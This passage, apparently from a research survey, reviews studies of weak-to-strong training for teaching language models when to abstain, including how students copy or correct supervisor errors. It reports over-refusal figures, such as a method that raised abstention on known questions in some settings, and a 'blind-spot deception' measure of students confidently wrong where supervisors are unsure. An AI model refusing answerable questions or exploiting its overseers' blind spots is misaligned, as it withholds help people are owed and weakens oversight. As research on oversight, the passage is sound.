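In their selective method, Lang and colleagues choose between two sources of labels for each question. They train the student to predict whether it knows the answer, using questions from ARC that have an answer key. If this predicted probability is above 0.8, the student's own answer becomes the label. Otherwise the method uses the supervisor's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions:

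new label = 0.9 × supervisor's label + 0.1 × weighted average of the other labels in the batch.

If the supervisor gives a proposed answer a 0.3 probability of being right and the average is 0.9, the new label is 0.36. This adjustment moves a label by at most 0.1, so nearly all real corrections come from the student's own answers.

With a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen supervisor and a 14-billion-parameter student, the method beat ordinary weak-to-strong training on all three tests.

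| Training | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's labels only | 88.1 | 80.9 | 81.4 |
| Same labels, plus training on ARC | 90.0 | 82.6 | 82.3 |
| Full selective method | 90.6 | 83.4 | 83.9 |
| True labels | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.7 |

The second row is a control in which the student also learned from true ARC labels but never used its own answers as labels. It achieved about three-quarters of the gain on SciQ, two-thirds on BoolQ and a third on CosmosQA, so much of the improvement seems to come from extra training with reliable labels, and the rest from correction.

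Predictions of what the student knows are also less accurate on unfamiliar tasks. A predictor trained on ARC had an AUC of 0.89 on SciQ, 0.64 on Winogrande (a test of commonsense reasoning), and 0.48 on GSM8K, slightly worse than chance. Even a predictor trained on GSM8K reached only 0.69 there. On such problems, the labels the method replaced would have almost no relation to what the student knows.

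### When a confident error becomes a label

All these methods treat confidence or consistency as evidence of truth. When a model is confidently wrong, correction can replace a right label with a wrong one, and the next round of training makes the model more confident in its mistake. *ProMix* (2022) describes this as a "vicious cycle" in image classification. Its method accepts a confident prediction only if it matches the given label. This prevents the cycle, but it also prevents this step from correcting any labels. The danger is probably greatest for rare kinds of question. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) cautions that cleaning may fail where an example has only a few labels and most of them are misleading.

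Confident errors do not always spoil training. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) studied reinforcement learning on mathematics in which the model's most common answer replaces the answer key. In all five models they tested, the weights changed in the same direction, within measurement error, as they would have with true answers, even though many of the replacement answers were wrong.

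Errors on different problems pushed the model in unrelated directions and cancelled out, while correct answers pushed it in a shared direction. A problem's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. When Wilson and colleagues deliberately flipped 30% of the true verdicts at random, the shared direction remained intact. Flipping the same share by a rule that targeted the longest right answers and the shortest wrong ones destroyed it. They expect self-labelling to fail on widely held misconceptions. Training on true answers still ended ahead of self-labelling.

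Two confident errors about unrelated subjects may cancel out in their effect on what a model learns about mathematics or geography, but probably not in their effect on when it learns to abstain. Each error also changes an "I don't know" label to "answer", so both train the model to answer instead of abstaining.

Suppose a student gives consistent answers to 100 questions and 80 are right. Verified labels would be "answer" for 80 questions and "abstain" for 20. A student that cannot tell the two groups apart would learn a probability of 0.8 for "answer", and with λ = 9 it would abstain on all 100. Self-correction changes every label to "answer", so the student learns a probability of 1 and answers every question, losing one point per question on average.

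A developer could limit this damage by checking a random sample of the corrected labels. If 80% are right, the training target for the whole group can be 0.8 instead of 1. The questions then stay in the training set, and the student still learns how often its confident answers are wrong.

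## Which supervisor errors does a strong student pick up?

A student sometimes corrects its supervisor's errors without filtering or relabelling. For example, the Qwen model that learned from GPT-2's verdicts on science answers recovered almost half of the performance gap. It corrected some of GPT-2's errors but absorbed others, repeating them on new questions. Which errors a student absorbs depends on what it can represent, how long it trains and how many labels it is given.

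### Wrong labels with correctly labelled neighbours

Asking a supervisor again cannot reveal a mistake that it makes every time. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) shows how a student can correct such a mistake by using the labels of similar questions, when it cannot fit the supervisor's errors without making further errors elsewhere.

Suppose a judge wrongly labels "What is the capital of Toledo District?" as unknown but correctly labels three paraphrases of it as known. A student that gives paraphrases the same label must disagree with either one of the judge's labels or three. Training favours disagreeing with one, which means labelling all four questions correctly.

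The main condition, called expansion, requires enough mislabelled questions to have correctly labelled neighbours. Among questions whose right label is "answer", suppose the student is right on a share u of those the supervisor labelled correctly. Expansion holds with strength c if, whenever u is large enough, at least a share c·u of the mislabelled questions have neighbours among the correctly labelled questions it got right. If the student also gives neighbours the same label, it must be right on at least that share of the mislabelled questions. With c = 0.8 and u = 0.95, it corrects at least 76% of them. A more general version of the theorem requires only that most neighbours get the same label.

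When there are two possible labels, the student's true error is

disagreement with the supervisor + α·(1 − 2v),

where α is the share of labels that are wrong and v is the share of those that the student corrects. A student that copies every label has no disagreement and v = 0, so its error is α, the same as its supervisor's.

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan tested the theory on IMDb film reviews. Their supervisor was a crude rule that labeled a review positive if it contained "incredible" more often than "horrible", and negative if the reverse. The student was a linear classifier on the fixed features of SentenceBERT, a model that turns text into lists of numbers. The table shows the worst results from five training runs and the upper limit on the student's error that the theory predicts from the measured expansion.

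| True label | Supervisor's error | Expansion c | Disagreement with supervisor | Predicted limit | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 12% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 29% | 37% | 35% |

By the formula above, the student corrected roughly 85% of the wrong labels on negative reviews but only about 40% on positive ones, where it did slightly worse than the rule. A student that only counts words could fit the rule perfectly using just "incredible" and "horrible", and it would then copy every error.

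The rule did not label reviews that contained neither word. The SentenceBERT student still classified these fairly well, with an error of 16% on negative reviews and 29% on positive ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan call this coverage expansion. In abstention training, it could let a model behave sensibly on borderline questions that sample selection removed, if enough of them resemble the questions that remain.

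A question's neighbours are a less reliable guide to its label near the knowledge boundary. For example, the two questions about Chicago's airports were similar but had different correct labels. A student that treats such questions alike will get one of them wrong even if its supervisor labelled both correctly.

### Misfit and inherited error

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measure how much of the supervisor's labelling the student fails to reproduce. They call the mean squared difference between the two models' predictions the misfit, and prove that

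student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit.

If the supervisor's squared error is 0.10 and the trained student still differs from it by 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06.

The proof is geometric. Training picks the function closest to the supervisor among those the student can represent. If the truth is also among them, the lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances.

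This argument assumes that the functions the student can represent form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. That holds for a linear layer on fixed features, but generally not for a fully fine-tuned network. A second theorem covers a student that can only approximate the truth and is trained on a limited number of labels. One of its extra error terms shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving that term takes 16 times as many labels.

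A large misfit is not a good sign if the student cannot represent the truth either, because it may then be discarding correct information. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact result that covers this case for a student trained by least squares on fixed features. The supervisor's error splits into a part that the student can represent, which it inherits, and a part that it cannot, which it filters out:

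supervisor's error = inherited part + filtered part

student's error = inherited part + A.

Here A is the error the student would make even with true labels. The student does better than its supervisor exactly when the filtered part is larger than A.

Li and Cai illustrate this with two situations in which the supervisors have the same average error.

| Situation | Inherited part | Filtered part | Supervisor's error | A | Student's error |
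|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly filterable errors | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Mostly imitable errors | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 6 |

These errors give a PGR of 0.67 in the first row and −0.33 in the second, so the more accurate of two supervisors may produce the worse student. In a simulation with many supervisors, Li and Cai found that the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when they did. All their experiments use synthetic data, and they do not show how often real supervisors behave this way.

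A student can also filter out more error if training penalises large weights, a standard form of regularisation. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) prove for linear regression that this penalty can make the student better than a supervisor that fitted noise in its training data because its own penalty was too small. If the supervisor's penalty was already large enough, the same kind of penalty cannot make the student better, but one better suited to the task can.

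With regularisation, inherited errors may even help. In an example from Li and Cai, the student's training halves every value it is given. If the true value is 1 and the supervisor gives 2, the student learns 1, whereas it would have learned 0.5 from the true label.

A supervisor that lacks a concept altogether does more lasting damage. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), another analysis of linear regression, finds that such a gap caps the student's performance. To match the supervisor's labels, the student discards information it could otherwise have learned.

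### Scattered errors and simple rules

No one appears to have measured how much of the error in honesty labels students inherit and how much they filter out, so the following claims about abstention are inferences. Students would tend to filter out errors scattered across unrelated questions, because no simple feature predicts where those errors fall. They would inherit an error that follows a rule, such as "obscure topics count as unknown", because the rule is easy to represent.

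Suppose a student reliably knows the answers to 800 of 1,000 questions, and its supervisor wrongly labels 100 of those 800 "abstain". If the 100 errors are scattered, the student cannot tell which questions they affect. It learns only that questions it knows are labelled "answer" 87.5% of the time. With λ = 1, it answers all 800, and the errors do no harm. If the 100 mislabelled questions are instead all the ones it knows on obscure topics, the student learns to abstain on those topics, including on new questions it could have answered.

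The comparison reverses when the threshold is high. With λ = 9, the student should answer only if its chance of being right is above 90%. The scattered errors lower the frequency of "answer" to 87.5%, so the student abstains on all 800 questions. If it learns the rule about obscure topics instead, it still abstains on only 100 of them.

This happens because the student filters out the irregular part of the scattered errors but not their average effect. It still learns that known questions are labelled "answer" 87.5% of the time, because that pattern is simple. This shifts the abstention threshold, as described earlier, and a developer can correct the shift by choosing a new cut-off on a clean anchor set. When the student has learned the rule about obscure topics, a new cut-off doesn't help, because the student scores known obscure questions as low as unknown ones.

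Expansion leads to the same conclusion about rules. A paraphrase of a question about an obscure topic is about the same topic, so its label is wrong too, and the student has no correctly labelled neighbours to learn from. This is probably why the model whose judge rejected answers about the capitals of some former states also refused questions about the capitals of others.

Greater ability can therefore help or hurt. A stronger student has more knowledge with which to correct its supervisor's mistakes, but it can also represent more of the rules behind them. This matters most when the supervisor reaches the limit of its knowledge before the student does. A strong student may well be able to learn to abstain on anything the supervisor finds hard.

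### How long to train, and on how many labels

In *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025), the student first corrects its supervisor's errors and later learns them. Each artificial training example contains random noise and an easy signal, a hard signal or both. The supervisor, a linear network, can use only the easy signal, so it guesses at random on examples that have only the hard one. The student, a two-layer network, can use both. It learns the hard signal from examples that also contain the easy one, because the supervisor labels those correctly.

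Oh and colleagues prove that, with plenty of data, at some early point in training the student gives the true label to every training example, including those the supervisor mislabelled, and makes almost no mistakes on new examples. In a simulation with 20,000 labels from a supervisor that was 85% accurate, the student's accuracy on new examples was nearly perfect early on, then fell as the student fitted more of the wrong labels. They observed this decline but did not prove that it must occur.

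They suggest that the wrong labels come to dominate the gradient. In every hundred examples of their simulation, the hard signal appears in about 45 with a right label and 15 with a wrong one. Each example's weight in the gradient is proportional to one minus the probability the student gives its label. While the student is undecided, the right labels have three times the total weight of the wrong ones. Once it gives every true label a probability of 0.99, the 45 right labels have a total weight of 0.45 and the 15 wrong ones have 14.85, and the student starts to unlearn the hard signal.

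However, a student can fit its supervisor's wrong labels and still make fewer errors than the supervisor on new examples. This happened in the simulation when the student was trained until it fitted 2,000 of the supervisor's labels. With only 75 labels, which it also fitted, the student did about as well as the supervisor. A test on altered images of handwritten digits showed a similar rise and fall. The student was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than its supervisor with 500 labels, 2.4 points more accurate with 1,000, and 0.7 points more accurate with 2,500. These differences are rough because the student's accuracy typically varied by one to four points between runs.

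Stopping training at the best point can make a student much more accurate than its supervisor. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies networks in which the first layer is random and only the second layer learns. For certain targets, with the best stopping time, the student's error scales as the square of its supervisor's, so reducing the supervisor's error tenfold reduces the student's a hundredfold. Other stopping times give a smaller improvement or none.

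Too many labels can make a student pick up its supervisor's errors, just as too much training can. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) analyses a linear student that has the same features as its supervisor and trains until it fits every label. The student does better than the supervisor only when the number of labels falls within a certain range, or in some cases within either of two separate ranges. It learns too little if there are too few labels and inherits the supervisor's noise if there are too many.

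Extra labels do not average out the noise here, because they all come from one fixed supervisor. If the supervisor is a linear function with p weights, p of its predictions are generally enough to determine every weight, and the student becomes an exact copy. Zeinalpour and Najafi find that when the student has more features than its supervisor, extra labels hurt if there are fewer labels than features, but help if there are more labels than features.

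Stopping early is riskier in abstention training, because a model may become too cautious before it learns when to answer, as Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle-solving model did. Agreement with the supervisor's labels can keep rising while the student gets worse, so a developer would do better to decide when to stop by tracking the student's score on a clean anchor set.

### Would a strong enough student copy everything?

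These theories mostly describe simple students. Charikar and colleagues, Li and Cai, and Zeinalpour and Najafi all use squared loss. Their main results cover linear models or linear layers on fixed features, and the student that Oh and colleagues analyse has only two layers. Moniri and Hassani point out that fine-tuning often changes the features too, and that Burns and colleagues got larger gains when it did. But a student whose features can change may also learn to represent errors that fixed features would have filtered out.

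A strong enough student could represent the supervisor itself, including its errors. The supervisor produced the labels, so they are evidence about how it labels. Given enough of them, an ideal Bayesian learner would predict the supervisor's label even where it knew that label was wrong.

Evidence in favour of imitating the supervisor can build up quickly. Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 10% of questions. One hypothesis is that the labels are correct apart from random errors at that rate, and another is that they match the supervisor's answers exactly. On average, each label multiplies the odds in favour of the second hypothesis by about 1.4. Even if the student starts with odds of a million to one in favour of the first, the second becomes more probable after about 43 labels.

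But the student's prior odds may favour the truth far more than that. In EleutherAI's interpretation of weak-to-strong training, the labels are stronger evidence for the weak model's heuristics than for the truth, but the student gives the truth a higher prior probability. Under the common assumption that each extra bit needed to describe a hypothesis halves its prior probability, the truth stays more probable after 5,000 labels only if describing the supervisor's errors takes more than about 2,300 bits.

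Listing 500 scattered errors takes about 500 bits, so a learner gains nothing by memorising them. A rule such as "obscure topics count as unknown" takes far fewer bits to state. The Bayesian argument is therefore consistent with the linear theories about which errors a student absorbs. The prior comes largely from pretraining, so it gives the least protection on questions unlike anything the student has seen.

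Another reply is that a student may be unable to imitate its supervisor even if it knows more. Suppose a supervisor labels nine in ten questions correctly and the rest according to a misconception. If the student can represent both the truth and the misconception, but not the pattern in which the supervisor switches between them, it will learn the truth, because that fits the labels better. This protection weakens as the student becomes stronger relative to its supervisor. The errors a student already makes also seem to matter. In experiments with language models trained on a teacher's feedback, *ErrOPD* (2026) found that Qwen3 students picked up a particular error if they already made it in about one sample in a thousand, but not if they started without it.

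A developer could also reduce the weight of each label, but a fixed reduction only delays imitation. At a tenth of the usual weight, imitation takes over after about 430 labels instead of 43. To prevent it, the weights would have to shrink fast enough for their total to stay below a fixed limit, however many labels the supervisor provides. Stopping training early limits the supervisor's influence in a similar way. But any such limit also weakens the effect of correct labels, so a student that starts with a poor sense of what it knows will learn less from the labels that could improve it.

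## What do experiments show about students trained on flawed labels?

In theory, a student filters out scattered errors and absorbs errors that follow a simple rule. Experiments mostly support this, at least for tasks where the supervisor labels the right answer directly. Very few involve abstention, and the one that comes closest uses a supervisor that learned from only 2,000 questions and has no factual knowledge of its own.

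### How often do students repeat a supervisor's mistakes?

In 2023, Burns and colleagues measured how often students and supervisors gave the same label to new examples. They used models from the GPT-4 family and 22 language tasks, each with two possible labels. After plain training, a student and its supervisor often agreed on noticeably more examples than the supervisor had labelled correctly, so the student must have repeated some of the supervisor's mistakes.

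Larger students repeated fewer of these mistakes, although they had more capacity to reproduce them. Burns and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model may have difficulty fitting a smaller model's errors when it trains on limited data. They warn that this may not hold when people supervise much more capable models, which will probably have learned a lot about how people make mistakes.

When a task has only two possible labels, the student's accuracy exceeds its agreement with the supervisor only if it corrects more than half of the supervisor's mistakes. This happened in a few settings with the confidence loss, which rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions.

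Longer training led the student to copy more of the supervisor's errors. When the gap between the two models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had finished one pass through the training set. Each example was still new to the student, so it could not have memorised the wrong labels and must have learned how the supervisor tends to err. Oh and colleagues derived a similar early success for a two-layer network and saw a similar decline in simulation. On the language tasks, stopping at the point of highest true accuracy gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, and 10 points higher than choosing the stopping point with the supervisor's labels. Burns and colleagues describe this as cheating, because it uses true labels, but a clean anchor set could serve the same purpose.

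In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) estimate more directly how many errors students absorb. They paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion and trained each pair on 15 of the same tasks, using the confidence loss. The students averaged 75.1% accuracy before training, 82.5% after training on weak labels and 86.3% after training on true ones. The supervisors averaged 79.2%, so the PGR was 0.46.

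Goel and colleagues then looked at the test questions that the supervisor got wrong but the student trained on true labels got right. The student trained on weak labels answered 71.9% of these correctly and repeated the supervisor's mistake on the other 28.1%. It also answered 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right but the student trained on true labels got wrong, which Goel and colleagues attribute to knowledge that the supervisor passed on. Chance probably explains part of the 28.1% and the 42.2%, because two training runs of the same model will also disagree on questions where the model is unsure.

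### Mistakes that are easy or hard to imitate

Burns and colleagues also built supervisors whose mistakes a student could reproduce exactly. They took the internal features that a medium-sized model computed for science questions from SciQ and trained linear supervisors on only some of these features, using 10,000 questions. The supervisors labelled another 13,000 questions, and linear students with access to more of the features learned from those labels. They tested three kinds of error:

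- When the labels came straight from such a supervisor, the student did little better than the supervisor and absorbed many of its mistakes.
- When random flips made the labels equally inaccurate, the student was much more accurate than its labels.
- When they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features, the student recovered roughly that supervisor's original accuracy.

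In the third case, the student removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones, much as Li and Cai's linear theory predicts.

In an even simpler test with full language models, Burns and colleagues ended every prompt with a sentence stating whether the supervisor thought the answer was correct, so the student could imitate its supervisor by copying one word. The average PGR fell to 0.002 with plain training and 0.046 with the confidence loss, compared with about 0.2 and 0.8 on the original tasks. Real honesty labels don't contain such an obvious cue, but a question's topic or length could have a similar effect if the supervisor's mistakes depended on it. In another test, Burns and colleagues flipped the labels of the longest prompts, and students learned those errors much faster than the errors of a real weak model. Liu and colleagues studied another kind of easily learned error, spurious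 correlations in image models.

Adding random errors to labels does not seem to stop students from imitating their supervisor. When Burns and colleagues added noise to weak labels, students matched the supervisor's labels less closely, especially early in training, but did not end up more accurate.

*From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026) compares a real model's mistakes with random ones on medical images. BiomedCLIP, a model trained on biomedical images and text, mislabelled 27.2% of the training images in PCAM, a set of tissue scans. Students trained on its labels reached an AUC of 0.84 to 0.85, which was 0.09 to 0.11 below students trained on true labels with 27.2% of them flipped at random. A second benchmark, of skin images, showed the same pattern. But on chest X-rays with 15 possible labels, BiomedCLIP's mistakes lowered AUC by 0.03 to 0.04 less than random flips did. This might be because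 most findings are rare, so random flips add false positives that far outnumber the true ones. Honesty labels resemble PCAM's in having only two values.

Label errors can also do more harm when they coincide with the student's own errors. *SIMIT* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, therefore measures a supervisor's error rate separately on the questions the original model gets right and wrong. If 10% of all labels are wrong, and they all fall within the 20% of questions the model gets wrong, half of the labels on those questions confirm the model's mistakes.

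In reinforcement learning on mathematics, labels that confirm a model's own errors reduce its accuracy gradually as their share grows. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect answer checkers, describes an experiment that replaced reference answers with wrong answers the model tended to give. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. In other experiments in the review, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the model worse than before, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

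These experiments concern which answer a student chooses. In abstention training, a supervisor that shares a student's false belief will label the question "answer", including for the confident errors that abstention training is most needed to prevent.

### When supervisor and student have the same blind spots

Goel and colleagues tested whether students learn more from supervisors that make different mistakes. They measured similarity as

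(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would have. For example, two models that are each right on 90% of two-option questions would agree on 82% of them by chance. If they agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities that each model gives to the options.

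Students gained more when they were less similar to their supervisors before training. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it fell to −0.35 once Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap between the two models, so most of the original correlation reflects how much better the supervisor was at the task. The remaining correlation is statistically significant, but it doesn't show that making a supervisor less similar to its student would help.

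More capable models also make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy on two difficult benchmarks, then compared models from different developers within each group. Similarity rose steadily with accuracy. Their preliminary analysis suggests that harder questions account for little of this increase. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that when two models are both wrong, they are more likely to give the same wrong answer if they are more accurate or come from the same developer. It notes that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so better models may agree on a wrong answer because it is nearly right.

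This trend concerns models of similar ability. A much weaker supervisor may have different blind spots from its student, but it also has more. The trend matters most for developers who use one leading model to label another's answers.

Choosing a supervisor from a different model family helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open-weight models judge the same true and false claims. If two models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, the share that both accept is

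p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂)).

With error rates of 20% and a correlation of 0.36, both models accept 9.8% of the false claims. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%, while halving both error rates instead lowers it to 4.2%.

Gorbett and colleagues read the verdicts from the models' internal activations and found average correlations of 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. Both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With a second way of reading the activations, the correlation was again lower across families, but the share of false claims both models accepted was slightly higher (8.9% across families and 8.4% within them). They did not train any model on another's verdicts, but the result suggests choosing a supervisor for its accuracy first and its family second.

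### A small supervisor for honesty

The most direct weak-to-strong evidence on honesty comes from Xie, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Honesty Alignment via Learning-to-Rank Supervision*. Their method, WHAT, is meant for developers with few reference answers. It starts with a model that they have already fine-tuned on 2,000 questions with known answers, and continues in four steps:

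1. The model writes several candidate responses to each question. A right answer earns 3 points, an abstention on an unknown question 2, an abstention on a known question 1 and a wrong answer 0.
2. A small three-layer network, which they call the honest head, reads the model's hidden state at the end of each candidate and learns to rank the candidates by these points.
3. For questions without reference answers, a program combines the head's score with the model's own probability for each candidate and picks the winner.
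4. The model trains on the winning responses, which may be answers or abstentions.

A question counts as known if more than 10% of the model's sampled answers are right. The honesty score averages the percentage of unknown questions on which the model abstains and the percentage of known questions on which it does not. A model that always abstains scores 50, and so does one that never abstains.

The table compares WHAT with ordinary fine-tuning on the 2,000 labelled questions. The model does not see the passages that the SQuAD questions are about here. WHAT's figures are for the version that ranks all the candidates together.

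| Model and test | Training | Abstained when unknown (%) | Abstained when known (%) | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, PopQA | Fine-tuning | 47.6 | 13.0 | 67.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, PopQA | WHAT | 60.2 | 15.3 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, SQuAD | Fine-tuning | 29.1 | 13.5 | 57.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, SQuAD | WHAT | 33.8 | 9.1 | 62.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, PopQA | Fine-tuning | 65.3 | 19.9 | 72.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B, PopQA | WHAT | 69.3 | 11.0 | 79.2 |

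WHAT increased abstention on unknown questions in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets. Abstention on known questions rose in five combinations and fell in four, so the method did not reliably reduce over-refusal. Xie and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Their test of what a model knows depends on how they phrase the prompt, and fine-tuning may damage the sense of uncertainty a model acquires in pretraining.

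Most of the gain came from the ranking. For Llama on PopQA, using the head to help choose among responses, without further training, raised the honesty score from 67.3 to 70.8. Training on the winning responses raised it to 72.5. In all six such comparisons that Xie and colleagues report, the trained model outscored the ranking that had supplied its labels by 1.0 to 1.8 points, a small weak-to-strong gain. The main results include no model trained on true labels for every question, so PGR can't be calculated from them.

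The results also depended on the balance between the head and the model's own probabilities. When Llama relied on the head alone, its over-refusal on PopQA rose sharply and its honesty score fell. Xie and colleagues suggest that the head had learned biases from its training data and that the model's probabilities helped to counteract them. When they ignored the head and chose the most probable response, the honesty score was barely higher than with fine-tuning.

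This is a limited test of whether a strong student corrects a weak supervisor, because the head chooses among the student's own responses using only the student's hidden states and what it learned from the 2,000 labelled questions. The more worrying case is a separate, weaker model, which would make its own factual errors and misjudge some answers that the student knows well.

The study also provides little evidence about the knowledge boundary. Xie and colleagues do not report results by correctness probability or measure which of the head's mistakes the trained model repeated. Their 10% cut-off would suit a developer who considers a wrong answer only a ninth as bad as a right one is good. If the two are weighted equally (λ = 1), a model should abstain on a question that it gets right one time in five, but the honesty score counts this as over-refusal. The score also does not depend on whether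 the model answers known questions correctly.

A related method, described in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), also trains models to express confidence with few correctness labels, in two stages.

### Errors planted on hard questions

No one appears to have published an experiment on label errors concentrated at the edge of a model's knowledge. Ideally, such an experiment would start with correct honesty labels, add errors only to borderline questions, and then measure when the model abstains.

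In the closest experiment, Burns and colleagues started with true labels and flipped those on which a student trained on true labels was least confident, until the error rate matched that of a real weak supervisor. At a 30% error rate, for example, the 30% of examples on which that student was least confident all have wrong labels, and the rest all have right ones. They compared this with flipping labels at random, on the longest or shortest prompts, and on the examples where the student was most confidently correct.

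PGR varied widely between these patterns even though the error rates were equal. The paper plots the results for each dataset but draws no separate conclusion about flips on the least certain examples. Those flips make every borderline label wrong, whereas roughly half of borderline honesty labels are usually wrong. The labels also indicate which answer is right, not whether the student should abstain.

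In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) trained linear classifiers on the internal features of Llama 2 70B, using 160 science and mathematics questions at either high-school or college level, and tested them on college questions. They gave the college training questions twice the label error rate of the high-school ones. Once the error rates reached about 10% for high-school questions and 20% for college ones, training on high-school questions gave better results on the college test than training on college questions.

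This is relevant to filters that keep mostly easy examples, such as the one used by Uzunoğlu and colleagues. If the aim is accuracy, removing the other examples may matter little when their labels are poor. Hase and colleagues found that, with correct labels, training on easy questions gave 70–100% of the improvement over the untrained model that training on hard questions did.

Burns and colleagues got less encouraging results on chess. After training on easy puzzles with correct solutions, models solved more puzzles overall but did no better than before, and sometimes slightly worse, on the hardest ones. On language tasks, including harder examples generally raised accuracy when the total number of examples stayed the same. Hard examples therefore often help when their labels are good, and the error rate at which they stop helping probably differs between tasks.

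Easy questions are a poorer substitute for borderline ones in abstention training, because a training set without borderline questions leaves the abstention threshold undetermined. Hase and colleagues did not test this, since their classifiers always had to choose an answer.

### Do students learn how confident to be?

A student can become more accurate than its supervisor and still be badly calibrated. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the calibration error of a student trained on weak labels. These bounds depend on the supervisor's own calibration. According to the paper, excessive training also makes the student fit the supervisor's errors. Its experiments with language models support these conclusions. For a developer with a high threshold, a supervisor's calibration may matter as much as its accuracy.

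Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, looked for cases where a student was confidently wrong and its supervisor was unsure. Their models judged which of two responses people would prefer. Suppose the supervisor gives the better response a 55% chance of being preferred and the student gives it 20%. The supervisor is nearly undecided, so its label doesn't justify the student's confidence in the worse response. They call this "blind-spot deception", although they measure only confidence, not intent to deceive.

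Experiments on two datasets of human preferences compared four combinations of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The student's errors were most strongly associated with how much its scores varied. The relationship between the student's and supervisor's scores was a weaker predictor, so the errors were not simply copied from the supervisor. In abstention training, a student could likewise learn to answer confidently where its labels were evenly split, but the models in these experiments did not have the option to abstain.

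Clear labels on easy tasks do not solve this problem either. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested ways of getting truthful judgements from Llama 3.1 70B without labels for the task itself. Some methods used no labels, and others learned from easy, labelled comparisons of numbers. The test mixed solutions to school mathematics problems with political value judgements that have no objectively right answer. A well-calibrated method would give extreme scores to the mathematics solutions and intermediate scores to the political judgements.

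Canavan and colleagues measured how much of the variation in each method's scores came from the mathematics. A share of 50% means that the method was about as confident about politics as about mathematics. None of the methods did well. All stayed below 60%, including some that distinguished right from wrong solutions with an AUC above 0.8. The researchers tested prompts and linear probes, and left open whether fine-tuning or weak-to-strong training would do better.

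## How could one tell whether the errors were corrected or copied?

A student can beat its supervisor overall while copying every error at the knowledge boundary. Accuracy and PGR don't reveal this, because both average over all the questions. To find out which errors a student corrected, a developer needs verified labels near the boundary that come from a different procedure than the one that labelled the training data.

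### What an average hides

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and the supervisor wrongly labels 40% of the 200 borderline questions and 5% of the 800 clear ones. That is 80 + 40 = 120 errors, so the supervisor is 88% accurate. A student that corrects all 40 errors on clear questions and copies all 80 on borderline ones is 92% accurate. If training on true labels would give 100%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is (92 − 88)/(100 − 88), or 33%. The student is still wrong on 40% of the borderline questions. Another student could get the same accuracy and PGR by correcting half of the borderline errors and nothing else.

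| | Errors on 800 clear questions | Errors on 200 borderline questions | Accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 40 | 80 | 88% | 0% |
| Student that corrects only clear questions | 0 | 80 | 92% | 33% |
| Student that corrects only borderline questions | 40 | 40 | 92% | 33% |

Both students agree with the supervisor on 96% of the questions, so overall agreement doesn't distinguish them either. Calculating PGR separately for clear and borderline questions does. The student that corrects only clear questions has a PGR of 100% on clear questions and 0% on borderline ones. The other student has a PGR of 0% on clear questions and 50% on borderline ones.

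The two students also score differently. Suppose λ = 1, borderline questions have η = 0.4 or 0.6, and clear ones have η = 0.05 or 0.95. A wrong decision then loses an average of 0.2 points on a borderline question and 0.9 on a clear one. The student that copies the borderline errors loses 16 points, while the other loses 44. Borderline errors matter more when the penalty λ is higher. With λ = 4, answering a question with η = 0.6 loses one point on average.

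Weak-to-strong studies usually report averages over whole datasets. For example, the selective method of Lang and colleagues had a PGR of 65% on SciQ and 15% on BoolQ with GPT-2 as the supervisor. Neither figure shows whether the student improved on the questions it had found hardest.

### Why unlabelled questions cannot settle it

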